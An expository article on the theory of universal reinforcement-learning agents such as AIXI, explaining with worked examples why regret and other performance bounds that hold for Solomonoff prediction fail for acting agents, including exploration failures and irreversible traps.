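# Why performance bounds for universal reinforcement-learning agents such as AIXI are hard to prove

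## The universal agent and what a performance bound measures

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an agent that learns by trial and error to collect reward in an unknown environment. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000, and his *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003) constructs it from two older theories. AIXI makes predictions using Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, which gives a rule for predicting data from an unknown computable source. It chooses actions using sequential decision theory, which goes back to John von Neumann and Richard Bellman and gives a rule for acting when the source is known.

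A performance bound for a universal agent is a theorem that limits how much reward the agent loses by starting out ignorant, or how long the losses continue. Solomonoff's predictor has sharp bounds of this kind, but AIXI mostly lacks them. Several desirable bounds have been proved impossible for any agent to meet.

### The interaction loop

At each step the agent takes an action, and the environment returns a percept, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward. For a robot, the actions might be motor commands, the observations camera images, and the reward a score from a human supervisor. Rewards can be scarce, as in the chess example that Hutter (2009) gives in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, where the reward is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at every other moment.

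The history is the sequence of actions, observations and rewards so far. A policy is a rule that chooses the next action from the history. An environment is a rule, possibly random, that produces the next observation and reward from the history and the latest action. The true environment, μ, is the one the agent is in.

Most work in reinforcement learning also assumes that the next percept depends only on the latest observation and action. Such environments are Markov decision processes, and their observations are usually called states. In a small one, an agent can return to a state and try a different action. AIXI does not make this assumption. Its environment may react to anything in the past, so only the whole history describes the agent's situation. Since histories only get longer, Hutter concludes that each state, here meaning a whole history, occurs at most once in the agent's life.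 The agent must therefore apply what it learns to new situations, and there is no obvious universal measure of how similar two histories are.

The value of a policy is the reward one should expect from following it in a given environment, from a given history onward. Over an unlimited future that sum may be infinite, so theorists usually discount: they give the reward at step *k* a weight γ<sub>k</sub>, and choose the weights so that their total is finite. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, a doctoral thesis supervised by Hutter, defines the value at step *t* as

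$$V^{\pi}_{\mu} = \frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma_k r_k\right],\qquad \Gamma_t=\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma_k,$$

where π is the policy and the expectation is conditional on the history so far. With rewards between 0 and 1, dividing by Γ<sub>t</sub> keeps the value between 0 and 1 as well.

The effective horizon is the number of steps ahead that carry all but a fraction ε of the remaining discount weight. Under geometric discounting, where each step counts γ times as much as the one before, the horizon is constant. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, it is 459 steps. Under other discounts, it can grow over time. If the weight at step *k* is 1/*k*², the horizon at step *t* is about 99*t* steps for the same ε. An agent with a longer horizon has more time to recover from an early mistake.

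Hutter gives an example of what goes wrong without discounting. Suppose an agent that works for √*l* days in a row may then take *l* days of holiday, and it receives reward only on holiday. An agent with 110 days to live works for 10 and rests for 100. An agent that lives forever can always get a longer holiday by working one more day, so it never stops working and receives no reward, even though it knows the rules perfectly.

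### From Kolmogorov complexity to AIXI

AIXI weighs the environments it might be in by their simplicity. The Kolmogorov complexity *K* of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes a fixed universal computer produce it. A string of one million ones has low complexity because a program for it needs fewer than 30 bits to state the number one million, plus a fixed overhead for the printing loop. A string of one million coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself, because there are far fewer short programs than strings of that length. Fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than the string.

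No program can compute *K* exactly. It can only be approximated from above, by finding shorter and shorter descriptions. *K* also depends on the choice of universal computer, though switching computers changes it by at most a constant. That constant does little harm in prediction, but it can determine how well an acting agent performs.

The complexity of an environment, *K*(μ), is the length of the shortest program that specifies its rules. Noise in the data does not increase it. A record of a million dice throws is long and incompressible, but the rules that generate it are short. Hutter assumes that the world also produces noisy data from compact laws.

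The universal mixture, written ξ, is a weighted average of all computable environments, with each environment ν weighted by roughly 2<sup>−*K*(ν)</sup>. An environment whose shortest program is ten bits longer than another's starts with about a thousandth of the weight. As the history grows, Bayes' rule shifts weight towards the environments that made the actual percepts likely, and a deterministic environment that would have returned a different percept loses all its weight at once. AIXI needs to assume only that the true environment μ is computable, which ensures that μ starts with some positive weight.

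AIXI is the agent that maximizes expected reward under this mixture. For an agent with a finite lifetime of *m* steps, Hutter writes the action at step *k* in one line:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

Here *a*, *o* and *r* stand for actions, observations and rewards, *U* is the universal computer, and ℓ(*q*) is the length of a program *q*. The agent chooses the action with the highest expected total reward, averaging over the percepts that could follow and assuming that it then picks the best next action for each percept, and so on to the end of its life. The formula weights each complete future by all the programs that would return exactly that sequence of percepts when given the whole sequence of actions, with short programs counting far more than long ones. The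 last sum is the universal mixture again, written over deterministic programs. It also covers noisy environments, because they are mixtures of deterministic ones.

The maxima and averages alternate because the agent controls its actions but not its percepts, and because each action can depend on the percepts before it. Replacing the averages with minima would give a rule that resembles minimax in chess, which assumes an opponent trying to do harm. The alternation also gives AIXI a reason to explore. The percept at step *k* determines which programs still fit at step *k* + 1, so the formula accounts for what the agent would learn from an action. AIXI therefore explores when, according to its own weights, doing so raises expected reward, though this may not be enough exploration.

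If one knew μ, one could replace the last sum with μ's probabilities, and the same formula would give the optimal policy for μ. An agent following that policy is the natural standard for judging AIXI's performance.

AIXI is incomputable because its formula runs over all programs, including those that never finish. Leike shows that an ordinary program can at least approach, in the limit, a version that only has to come within ε of the best value. But performance bounds count steps of interaction, not computation. Hutter illustrates the difference with RSA encryption. Recovering an encrypted message means factoring a huge number, which no known classical algorithm does in reasonable time. Yet a brute-force program for this is very short, so AIXI would have little to learn and would need few steps to learn it. Every bound discussed from here on assumes unlimited computing power, so the remaining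 difficulties concern information.

### Four kinds of guarantee

"The agent learns to act well" can mean several things, and these meanings differ even in a bandit, an environment in which each reward depends only on which of several slot-machine arms the agent has just pulled. Suppose there are two arms. The left arm always gives a reward of 0.6. The right arm either always gives 1 or always gives 0, and the agent does not know which. In fact it gives 1. The discount is geometric with γ = 0.9.

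**Regret** is the total undiscounted reward an agent loses over its first *m* steps compared with the best policy for the true environment. A regret bound is an upper limit on this loss as a function of *m*. If the limit grows more slowly than *m*, the average loss per step goes to zero. For bandits with *k* arms and random payouts, the worst-case regret of the best algorithms grows roughly like √(*km*), so taking four times as many steps only about doubles the regret.

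**Sample complexity** counts steps instead of reward. A sample-complexity bound states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent's value is more than ε below the optimal value on at most *C*(ε, δ) steps. For finite Markov decision processes, Leike quotes a bound that, ignoring logarithmic factors, is proportional to the number of possible transitions between states, to 1/ε² and to 1/(1 − γ)³. Halving ε therefore makes the bound about four times as large. Such a bound does not directly help with AIXI, because its states are histories and there is no useful finite limit on their number.

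**Asymptotic optimality** requires only that the gap between the agent's value and the optimal value shrink to zero over time. It doesn't limit how long this takes, so an agent that wastes its first billion steps can still be asymptotically optimal.

**Bayes-optimality** means that no policy does better on average under a given prior, the weights an agent assigns to environments before it has seen anything. AIXI is Bayes-optimal for the universal mixture by definition, so this needs no proof. How well a Bayes-optimal agent does in the true environment depends on the prior. Suppose the agent gives probability *p* to the lucky case in which the right arm pays 1. Pulling that arm once, and returning to the left arm if it pays nothing, has an expected value of *p* + (1 − *p*) × 0.9 × 0.6. Staying with the left arm has a value of 0.6, so trying the right arm is worthwhile only if *p* exceeds about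 13 percent. If the right arm does pay 1, an agent that starts at 20 percent pulls it at once and loses nothing. An agent that starts at 10 percent never pulls it, because it learns nothing about the right arm from pulling the left one and its estimate stays at 10 percent.

The table compares this second agent with two other policies. One, adapted from a schedule in Leike, pulls the right arm except at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on.

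| Policy | Regret after 1,000 steps | Regret after 1,000,000 steps | Steps with a value gap above 0.03 | Gap shrinks to zero? | Bayes-optimal at *p* = 10%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 400 | 400,000 | all | no | yes |
| Right, except at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, … | 4 | 8 | infinitely many | no | no |
| Left for 1,000 steps, then right forever | 400 | 400 | 1,000 | yes | no |

The only Bayes-optimal policy of the three has by far the worst long-run regret. The second policy has tiny regret but fails two of the other tests, because it never stops returning to the left arm, and each time it does, its value drops at least 0.04 below the optimum. Its gap from the optimum, averaged over time, does go to zero, which some authors accept as a weaker form of asymptotic optimality.

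Only regret bounds and sample-complexity bounds give a number that one could compare with an agent's lifetime. Regret is counted from the first step, so it includes the consequences of the agent's early actions, whereas sample complexity and asymptotic optimality compare the agent with the best policy from the history it has already reached. This difference matters a great deal in an environment where one action can ruin all later reward, but hardly at all in a bandit, where the same arms always remain available.

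### The open challenge

In 2003, Hutter expected AIXI to be universally optimal, meaning that no other program could learn significantly faster, counted in interaction steps. He gave arguments for this but no quantitative bound. He called rigorous proofs of non-asymptotic value bounds, which hold after a finite number of steps, "the major theoretical challenge", and asked for both general bounds and tighter ones for special environments. Part of the difficulty was stating the goal, since "we cannot have a proof if we don't know what to prove".

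Hutter also wanted theorems that remain useful for an agent whose actions and percepts are about 2<sup>16</sup> bits long and who lives for about 2<sup>32</sup> (four billion) steps. There are around 2<sup>65536</sup> possible combinations of action and percept, so such an agent cannot try them all. A bound that becomes informative only after the agent has done so is correct but useless.

Six years later, Hutter still saw no convincing notion of optimality, and he considered the convergence results for AIXI much weaker than those for prediction. By 2016, Leike had concluded that finite guarantees, such as precise regret bounds or convergence rates, are impossible in this general setting without additional assumptions.

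## Why prediction has a strong bound and acting does not

Solomonoff's predictor and AIXI use the same universal mixture. The predictor's total error over an endless sequence is provably finite and at most proportional to the complexity of the source. Most of the proof also works for an agent, but it does not bound the error in predicting the results of actions the agent does not take.

### Solomonoff's convergence bound

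Suppose a source with an unknown but computable rule μ produces a sequence of bits. Before each bit, the predictor uses the mixture ξ to assign a probability to the bit being 0, and then it sees the bit. Its predictions do not affect the source.

The mixture is a sum of non-negative terms, one of which is μ multiplied by its weight of 2<sup>−*K*(μ)</sup>. Dropping all the other terms can only make the sum smaller. So for every finite sequence *x*, up to a constant factor,

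$$\xi(x)\;\ge\;2^{-K(\mu)}\,\mu(x).$$

If *K*(μ) is 20 bits, the mixture never gives a sequence less than about a millionth of its true probability. That factor of a million covers the whole sequence, however long, so the average shortfall per bit is very small in a long sequence.

The chain rule of probability makes this precise. The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its bits, each conditional on the bits before it. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

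$$\sum_{t=1}^{n}\ln\frac{\mu(x_t\mid x_{<t})}{\xi(x_t\mid x_{<t})}\;=\;\ln\frac{\mu(x_{1:n})}{\xi(x_{1:n})}\;\le\;K(\mu)\ln 2 .$$

The right-hand side does not depend on *n*, so the sum of the mixture's errors, measured as logarithms of probability ratios, stays within a fixed bound however many predictions it makes.

It remains to express the errors in a more familiar unit. Averaged over the bits that the source might produce, each term of the sum is at least twice the squared difference between the mixture's probability and the true one. Dividing by two gives the bound that Solomonoff proved in 1978, which Hutter states, up to an additive constant, as

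$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\xi(0\mid x_{<t})-\mu(0\mid x_{<t})\big)^2\Big]\;\le\;\frac{\ln 2}{2}\,K(\mu).$$

For *K*(μ) = 20, the limit is about 6.9. Each step where the predicted probability is off by more than 0.1 adds at least 0.01 to the total squared error, so the expected number of such steps in an infinite sequence is at most 693.

The bound limits the total error but not its timing. Hutter (2009), in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, points out that the mixture keeps giving the wrong bit at step *t* a probability of at least roughly 2<sup>−*K*(*t*)</sup>, because a program needs only about *K*(*t*) extra bits to reproduce the sequence up to step *t* and then deviate. At a step with a short description, such as step 2<sup>30</sup>, the mixture gives the wrong bit noticeably more probability than at neighbouring steps. Such steps are rare enough that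 the sum of these errors stays finite.

### Hutter's loss bound

People usually make predictions to decide something. Hutter's course slides, *Universal Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of choosing between an umbrella and sunglasses. Taking the umbrella gives a loss of 0.1 on a sunny day and 0.3 on a rainy one. Taking sunglasses gives a loss of 0 on a sunny day and 1 on a rainy one. The umbrella has the lower expected loss when the probability of rain exceeds 12.5 percent. A forecaster who estimates 40 percent when the true probability is 60 percent therefore takes the umbrella, as they would if they knew the true probability, and the error adds no loss.

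Hutter's loss bound covers every decision problem of this kind in which each step costs between 0 and 1. Let *L* be the expected total loss of an informed predictor, which knows μ, over the first *n* steps. Let *L*<sub>ξ</sub> be the loss of a predictor that uses the universal mixture instead. Each picks the option with the lowest expected loss at every step. Then

$$L_{\xi}-L\;\le\;2\ln 2\cdot K(\mu)+2\sqrt{L\cdot\ln 2\cdot K(\mu)} .$$

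With *K*(μ) = 20 again, if the informed predictor loses nothing, not knowing μ adds at most about 28 units of loss over the entire future. If the informed predictor loses 1,000 because the source is noisy, the extra loss is at most about 263. If it loses one million, the extra loss is at most about 7,500, less than 1 percent. The average extra loss per step shrinks at least as fast as 1/√*n*.

The bound also limits how much better any other predictor could do. If the universal predictor has lost 1,263, then every other predictor, including one designed with full knowledge of the source, has an expected loss of at least about 998. Hutter concludes that sequence prediction has a universal solution if computational limits are ignored.

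The argument is even simpler when the sequence contains no randomness. The predictor always names the bit that the mixture makes more probable. When it is wrong, the true bit had a probability of at most one half, so the error removes at least half of the remaining weight. The program that generates the true sequence is never removed, and its weight is 2<sup>−*K*</sup>. The total weight therefore starts at 1 and never falls below 2<sup>−*K*</sup>, so it can halve at most *K* times. For a sequence whose shortest program is 20 bits long, the predictor makes at most 20 errors.

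The strong bound for prediction depends on the predictor's choices having no effect on what it observes. Carrying an umbrella does not change tomorrow's weather, so the predictor can minimize today's expected loss without planning ahead. It also sees the weather whether or not it brought the umbrella, so it can work out the loss from the other choice. An agent has to plan because its actions can change what happens later, and it sees only the results of the actions it takes.

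### Learning only about one's own actions

The convergence proof carries over to agents when ξ and μ are also conditioned on the actions, so that they give the probability of the next percept after the history and the latest action. Hutter calls the actions "pure spectators" in the argument. The mixture still contains μ with a weight of 2<sup>−*K*(μ)</sup>, and the chain rule still applies, so the total squared error of AIXI's predictions about the next percept is also finite, with a bound again proportional to *K*(μ).

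AIXI plans many steps ahead, so it also needs good predictions about the distant future. Hutter (2009) reports that the mixture converges to the truth even when the horizon has no limit, although convergence can then be slow.

Good predictions of future rewards give good estimates of value. Leike proves this for any learning rule whose predictions merge with the truth, roughly meaning that its probabilities for future percepts approach the correct ones. Bayesian mixtures satisfy the condition, and so do methods that pick the hypothesis giving the shortest description of the data. If an agent follows policy π in the true environment, then

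$$V^{\pi}_{\xi}-V^{\pi}_{\mu}\;\to\;0 ,$$

where both values start from the history the agent has reached. Theorists call this on-policy value convergence, because it concerns the policy that the agent actually follows.

The theorem does not guarantee off-policy convergence, which would mean that the estimates also become correct for policies the agent does not follow. *Exploration Potential* (2016) points out that the agent's model of the environment need not converge to the truth, and that the agent may never learn to predict the value of the optimal policy.

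In the two-armed bandit from the previous section, for example, the agent that assigns the right arm only a 10 percent chance of giving a reward always pulls the left arm. It expects a reward of 0.6 and receives 0.6 at every step, so its on-policy prediction error is zero from the start, even though the right arm would have given 1.

The proof cannot rule this out, because the expectation in the bound covers only histories that the agent's own policy produces. Bayes' rule changes the relative weight of two environments only when they assign different probabilities to something that has happened. If they differ only on histories that the agent does not produce, the ratio of their weights stays at its prior value. Prediction does not have this problem, because every source assigns a probability to the next bit and the predictor always sees that bit.

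Overrating an untried action also has different effects from underrating it. If the agent in the bandit overrates the right arm, it pulls that arm and corrects its estimate, but if it underrates the arm, it avoids it and never gets the evidence to correct the estimate. In a bandit, the agent can prevent this by being too optimistic, which loses little reward. In an environment with traps, optimism fails because it can lead the agent to try an action that ruins all later reward.

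### The uniform condition

Hutter looked for a condition under which convergence along the agent's path would be enough to meet a modest target, that the proportion of AIXI's suboptimal actions go to zero. He compared each action with the one an informed agent would take from the same history.

The serious obstacle is that AIXI compares the action it takes with actions it does not take, but its predictions are guaranteed to converge only for the actions it takes. A minor obstacle is that when two actions have nearly equal values, a tiny prediction error can reverse their order, and AIXI may go on choosing the slightly worse one. Weighting each mistake by the value lost solves this second problem.

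Hutter calls an environment uniform if the mixture's errors about untried actions are at most a fixed multiple of its error about the action taken. Write *h* for the history, *a* and *x* for the actual action and percept, and *a*′ and *x*′ for any alternatives. For some constant *c*, the condition is

$$\big|\mu(x'\mid h,a')-\xi(x'\mid h,a')\big|\;<\;c\,\big|\mu(x\mid h,a)-\xi(x\mid h,a)\big| ,$$

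at least on average. The right-hand side goes to zero by the convergence theorem and takes the left-hand side with it. For a uniform environment and a bounded horizon, the weighted proportion of suboptimal actions then goes to zero.

The condition holds when the agent learns about all the other actions by trying one. Suppose an agent guesses a bit, gets a reward of 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one, and already knows these rules. The chance that 0 is correct and the chance that 1 is correct add up to one, so the agent's error about one guess is the same size as its error about the other.

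Hutter notes, without giving an example, that some relevant environments are not uniform. The bandit is one of them. The agent's error about the left arm is zero, but its error about the right arm is 0.9, because it assigns a 10 percent chance to a payment that is certain. No multiple of the first error can therefore bound the second. The same can happen wherever the only way to learn about an option is to try it, as with an unopened door or an untested drug. The uniform condition thus excludes the environments in which exploration matters most.

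### A greedy agent that never looks

An agent can fail even without an overly pessimistic prior like the one in the bandit. In a smaller example from Hutter, the prior is exactly right. The example is a type of problem he calls function minimization. The agent proposes an input, the environment returns the value of an unknown function at that input, and the agent tries to keep the values low. Hutter's applications include searching for molecules that taste like strawberry and paintings that a particular person will like. In such cases, trying an input may be the only way to learn its value.

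The example has two inputs, 0 and 1, and the function's value at each is 1, 2, 3 or 4. The 16 possible functions are equally likely. On each trial, a greedy agent picks the input with the lowest expected value. At first both inputs have an expected value of 2.5, and the agent breaks the tie by picking input 0. Suppose it sees the value 2.

For the second trial, input 0 has a known value of 2, while input 1 still has an expected value of 2.5. The agent picks input 0 again and sees 2. It has learned nothing new, so it faces the same choice at the third trial and repeats input 0 forever. There was a one in four chance that input 1 had the value 1, in which case the agent's result is one unit higher than necessary at every trial.

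Looking further ahead solves this particular problem. If *n* trials remain, staying with input 0 gives a total loss of 2*n*. Testing input 1 gives an average loss of 2.5 on the first trial, and the agent can then use whichever input has the lower loss, averaging 1.75 on each remaining trial. The expected total is 2.5 + 1.75(*n* − 1), which is less than 2*n* when *n* exceeds 3. An agent that plans at least four trials ahead therefore tests input 1, and one that plans exactly three ahead is indifferent.

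Greedy choice was optimal in the weather example because the forecaster received the same information each day whatever it predicted. In function minimization, the agent's choice of trial determines what it learns, so a trial that looks worse now can lead to better results later. Hutter (2000), in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, gives this as the reason function minimization already has nearly the full complexity of general AI.

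His own version of the agent minimizes the sum of the values over *m* trials. He proved that, with the universal mixture in place of the known prior and a sufficiently long horizon, this agent eventually tries every input if there are finitely many. The proof does not bound how much the search adds to this sum, and by 2003 he had no rigorous results on how good the agent's guesses are.

### AIXI as a sequence predictor

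Hutter examined how AIXI performs at sequence prediction, a task that needs no exploration. If exploration were the only difficulty, AIXI should do as well on such tasks as Solomonoff's predictor.

In his setup, the agent's action at each step is a guess, 0 or 1, for the next bit. The environment returns a reward of 1 if the guess is correct and 0 if it is wrong. There is no other observation, because the guess and the reward together determine the bit.

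When the source μ is known, the agent that maximizes expected reward under μ chooses the most probable bit at every step, whatever its horizon, just as the best predictor does. Its expected reward over *m* steps is *m* minus its expected number of errors.

AIXI knows neither μ nor that it is facing a prediction task. Solomonoff's mixture contains programs that print bits, whereas AIXI's contains programs that read the agent's guesses and return rewards. Most of AIXI's programs have nothing to do with prediction. In some, guessing 0 is always rewarded. In others, no guess is ever rewarded, or a guess determines the next cycle's reward. The mixture assigns probabilities to rewards given guesses but not to the guesses themselves, and Hutter (2000) identifies this as one reason bounds for AIXI are hard to prove. He leaves open an alternative definition in which the mixture also assigns probabilities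 to actions.

To get any bound, Hutter considers only deterministic computable sequences and has AIXI maximize only the next reward. Looking one step ahead is enough for prediction but not for the other tasks that AIXI is supposed to handle. A longer horizon could cause more prediction errors, since AIXI might guess wrong on purpose to test whether a wrong guess leads to reward later.

Even in this setting, the bound Hutter proved is about 2<sup>*K*</sup> errors, where *K* is the complexity of the sequence. For *K* = 20, the bound is about a million errors.

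The proof tracks the total weight of the programs still consistent with the history, which starts at no more than 1. One of these programs stores the true sequence, compares each guess with the correct bit and returns the appropriate reward. It is only a few bits longer than the sequence's shortest program, which has length *K*, so its weight is about 2<sup>−*K*</sup>, and it always stays consistent with the history.

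Suppose the agent guesses 0 when the correct bit is 1. The agent preferred 0, so the programs that predicted a reward for guessing 0 had at least as much total weight as those that predicted a reward for guessing 1. The second group includes the true program, so both groups had a weight of at least 2<sup>−*K*</sup>. The reward of 0 contradicts the first group and removes its weight. Each error thus removes at least 2<sup>−*K*</sup> from a total of at most 1, so the agent can make at most about 2<sup>*K*</sup> errors. In Hutter's interpretation, each error eliminates at least one program of up to about *K* bits, and there are only about 2<sup>*K*</sup> such programs.

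Each error by Solomonoff's predictor removes at least half of the remaining weight, because the probabilities of the two options add up to one and the predictor chooses the more probable option. AIXI compares the probability of reward after guessing 0 with the probability of reward after guessing 1, and these need not add up to one. If they are 1 percent and 0.9 percent, AIXI guesses 0, and a wrong guess removes only 1 percent of the remaining weight.

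For example, the agent's mixture includes a very short program that returns a reward of 0 whatever the agent does. Each wrong guess gets a reward of 0, as this program predicts, so its share of the remaining weight grows. A single correct guess eliminates it, but slightly longer programs that give a reward on only a few occasions can take its place. Solomonoff's mixture contains no such program, since no sequence can make both possible guesses wrong.

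The table compares the limits on the number of errors for a deterministic sequence, leaving out additive constants in *K*.

| Complexity *K* of the sequence | Solomonoff's predictor, by Hutter's loss bound | AIXI looking one step ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 14 | about 1,000 |
| 20 bits | 28 | about 1 million |
| 32 bits | 44 | about 4.3 billion |
| 100 bits | 139 | about 10<sup>30</sup> |

For the lifetime of 2<sup>32</sup> steps that Hutter had in mind, the limits in the right-hand column are uninformative once *K* reaches 32 bits, the length of four typed characters. The missing constants make this worse. If the choice of universal computer adds ten bits to *K*, the predictor's limit rises by 14 errors, while AIXI's limit becomes a thousand times larger.

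### Whether the exponential bound is necessary

The 2<sup>*K*</sup> figure is an upper limit, and AIXI may make far fewer errors. Hutter wrote that AIXI would be inadequate for realistic applications if this bound were sharp, but he expected the true limit to be proportional to *K*, as it is for Solomonoff's predictor. He said he had "only weak arguments" for this, namely that the formulas for the two predictors look alike and that he had been unable to construct a sequence on which AIXI makes more errors than some multiple of *K*.

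The resemblance between the formulas is weak evidence, because the halving argument fails exactly where they differ. The failed search for a bad sequence is better evidence, though such a sequence might be hard to find even if it exists. In Hutter's OnlyOne environments, which reward a single action among very many, no agent can guarantee fewer than about 2<sup>*K*</sup> errors, but this does not settle the case of prediction. When only two guesses are possible, a wrong guess reveals the right one to any agent that knows the rules. AIXI would first have to learn the rules, which are short.

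Hutter also suggested a way to make a weak bound useful. Suppose the agent's early percepts contain a lot of information about the environment, in any form. Given that history, the shortest description of μ may be only a few bits long. If the bound for the remaining steps depended on this shorter description, a limit of 2<sup>20</sup> errors could shrink to a few. One would then only need to show that enough information arrives early.

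For this to work, an environment's weight after a given history would have to be about 2 to the power of minus its complexity given that history. Hutter (2009) reports that this does not hold for weights of the form 2<sup>−*K*</sup>. He thought it might hold if essentially equal environments were grouped together, and he called recovering this property highly important. If it held, he expected bounds like this one to fall to a small constant.

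In the same list, he asked whether AIXI predicts as well as Solomonoff's scheme. He called the question important for universal AI and ranked it among the harder problems. Two years later, *Algorithmic Randomness as Foundation of Inductive Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence* (2011) still described it as unclear whether AIXI reduces to Solomonoff's predictor on prediction tasks.

The strong bound returns if the mixture contains only passive environments, in which actions do not affect what happens next. Hutter notes that AIXI is then identical to Solomonoff's predictor. But the designer has to know in advance that the environment is passive, and AIXI was meant for environments that the agent's actions do affect.

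## Irreversible mistakes and linear regret

In sequence prediction, an agent loses one unit of reward for a wrong guess but can still earn full reward on later guesses. In other environments, one bad action can eliminate the agent's reward at every later step, however quickly it learns from the mistake. The class of all computable environments includes such cases, so no agent can guarantee sublinear regret over the whole class.

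### The HeavenHell example

Hutter's example has two environments, μ<sub>0</sub> and μ<sub>1</sub>, and the agent does not know which one it is in. It can take action 0 or action 1 at each step, but only its first action affects its rewards. In μ<sub>1</sub>, starting with action 1 leads to heaven, where every reward is 1, and starting with action 0 leads to hell, where every reward is 0. In μ<sub>0</sub>, action 0 leads to heaven and action 1 to hell.

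The best policy for the true environment collects *m* units of reward in *m* steps. The table shows how much less an uninformed agent can expect to collect.

| First action | Regret in μ<sub>0</sub> | Regret in μ<sub>1</sub> |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | *m* |
| 1 | *m* | 0 |
| 1 with probability *p*, otherwise 0 | *pm* | (1 − *p*)*m* |

A deterministic agent has regret *m* in one of the two environments. Randomizing can reduce the larger regret to *m*/2 but no further, because the two regrets in the last row add up to *m*. An agent with *p* = 1/2 has regret *m*/2 in both environments. *Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Without Episodes* (Osband and Van Roy, 2016) gives the same lower bound on expected regret for an agent that knows everything about the problem, including that the two environments are equally likely, except which one it is in.

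The agent learns which environment it is in from the first reward, but by then it can do nothing with the knowledge, so slow learning does not cause the regret. Both environments also have very short programs, so complexity does not cause it either: *K*(μ) stays small and fixed while the regret grows with *m*. Therefore no function of *K*(μ) alone, not even an exponential one, can bound the regret of a general agent.

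Hutter had considered requiring a policy whose total reward, in every environment, falls short of the best possible by an amount that grows more slowly than *m*. HeavenHell rules this out even for computable environments, because both of its environments are computable and no policy does well in both. Leike calls a class of environments learnable if some algorithm has a sublinear regret guarantee for it, and concludes that the general reinforcement-learning problem is not learnable.

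### A limit on every agent

If the class contained only μ<sub>1</sub>, an agent could start with action 1 and have no regret, and likewise for μ<sub>0</sub> and action 0. The impossibility comes from putting both environments in one class, and it applies to AIXI, any other algorithm and a person facing the same choice. Hutter argues that one cannot blame an agent for failing at tasks that no policy can solve.

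A prior can reduce the problem but not remove it. Suppose an agent gives μ<sub>1</sub> a probability of 90 percent. It starts with action 1, and its regret, averaged over its prior, is *m*/10. No policy has a lower average, but this average still grows in proportion to *m* unless the agent gives one of the environments a probability of zero.

Irreversible choices can cause linear regret even in an agent that knows the environment perfectly. Regret counts undiscounted reward, but the agent usually maximizes discounted reward, and Leike points out that this short-sightedness can lead to large losses when a choice cannot be undone. Suppose the first action selects either a reward of 1 for ten steps and nothing afterwards, or a reward of 0.5 forever. With γ = 0.9, the first option has a normalized discounted value of about 0.65 and the second has 0.5, so the informed agent chooses the first.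 After 1,000 steps it has collected a total reward of 10, when it could have collected 500.

### How standard theory assumes traps away

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) defines a trap as a state that, once reached, forces regret to grow at least linearly. Most regret bounds for Markov decision processes depend on the assumption that there are no traps.

The usual assumption concerns how easily an agent can get from one state to another. Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, define the diameter *D* of a process by the requirement that, for any two states, some policy travels from one to the other in at most *D* steps on average. With *S* states and *A* actions, their algorithm has a regret after *m* steps of at most about

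$$D\,S\sqrt{A\,m},$$

ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. They also prove that no algorithm can guarantee less than about √(*DSAm*). For 10 states, 2 actions, a diameter of 5 and a million steps, the two formulas give roughly 71,000 and 10,000.

A finite diameter *D* limits the damage from any one mistake, because the agent can always return to its earlier state in about *D* steps. In HeavenHell no policy leads from hell to heaven, so the diameter is infinite and the bound is vacuous.

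Theorists call a process with a finite diameter communicating. Ergodicity is a stronger condition, which requires the agent to keep reaching every state under every policy. If a robot can visit every room of a building but can also choose to stay in one room forever, the process is communicating but not ergodic. *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (2025) describes the finite-diameter assumption as fairly standard and much weaker than ergodicity. Osband and Van Roy use their version of HeavenHell to show that, unless the environment periodically restarts, an algorithm needs some assumption about connections between states to guarantee sublinear regret.

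The assumption can hold formally and still be of little use. Suppose heaven and hell each had an exit back to the start that opened once in a million attempts. The process would be communicating, with a diameter of about a million. But with three states and two actions, the upper bound would exceed *m*, the most an agent can lose, until *m* reached about 18 trillion. For an agent with a shorter life, the bound guarantees no more than it would in an environment with a true trap.

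These conditions also do not transfer directly to AIXI. If each history counts as a state, the agent never returns to any state, so the diameter is infinite even in a bandit, where no mistake is permanent. A suitable condition has to refer to value instead. Recoverability does this by requiring that an agent that switches late to the optimal policy can still regain most of the value. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) uses that condition to prove sublinear regret and notes that worst-case regret is linear without it.

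The other common approach is to divide the agent's life into episodes and reset the environment after each one, as when a player starts a new game after losing. This suits training in a simulator, but Kosoy gives the examples of controlling an expensive spacecraft and performing surgery, where it does not work if no simulation captures enough of the physical world to train the agent safely.

### Counting wrong decisions

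Hutter proposed allowing environments with traps but replacing regret with a different target, that the proportion of AIXI's suboptimal actions go to zero. He also used this target for uniform environments. Actions are judged from the history AIXI has reached, and each suboptimal one counts as a single wrong decision, however much reward AIXI later loses because of it.

An agent that goes to hell makes only one mistake. Every action there gives 0, so even a fully informed agent in the same position could do no better, and all later decisions count as correct. Yet after a million steps the regret is a million. If each wrong decision is weighted by the value it loses, with value scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the total is still at most one. If the weight were instead the total reward lost over the agent's lifetime, that first decision would have a weight of *m*, and the loss would again be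 linear.

With this measure, HeavenHell no longer prevents a general theorem. Hutter also argued that the measure is fair, because an agent should not be blamed too much for a single wrong decision when it had too little information to make the right one. He expected AIXI to meet the target in every environment relevant to AI and thought a proof might be feasible, but warned that theorems of this type are often too weak to be useful in practice.

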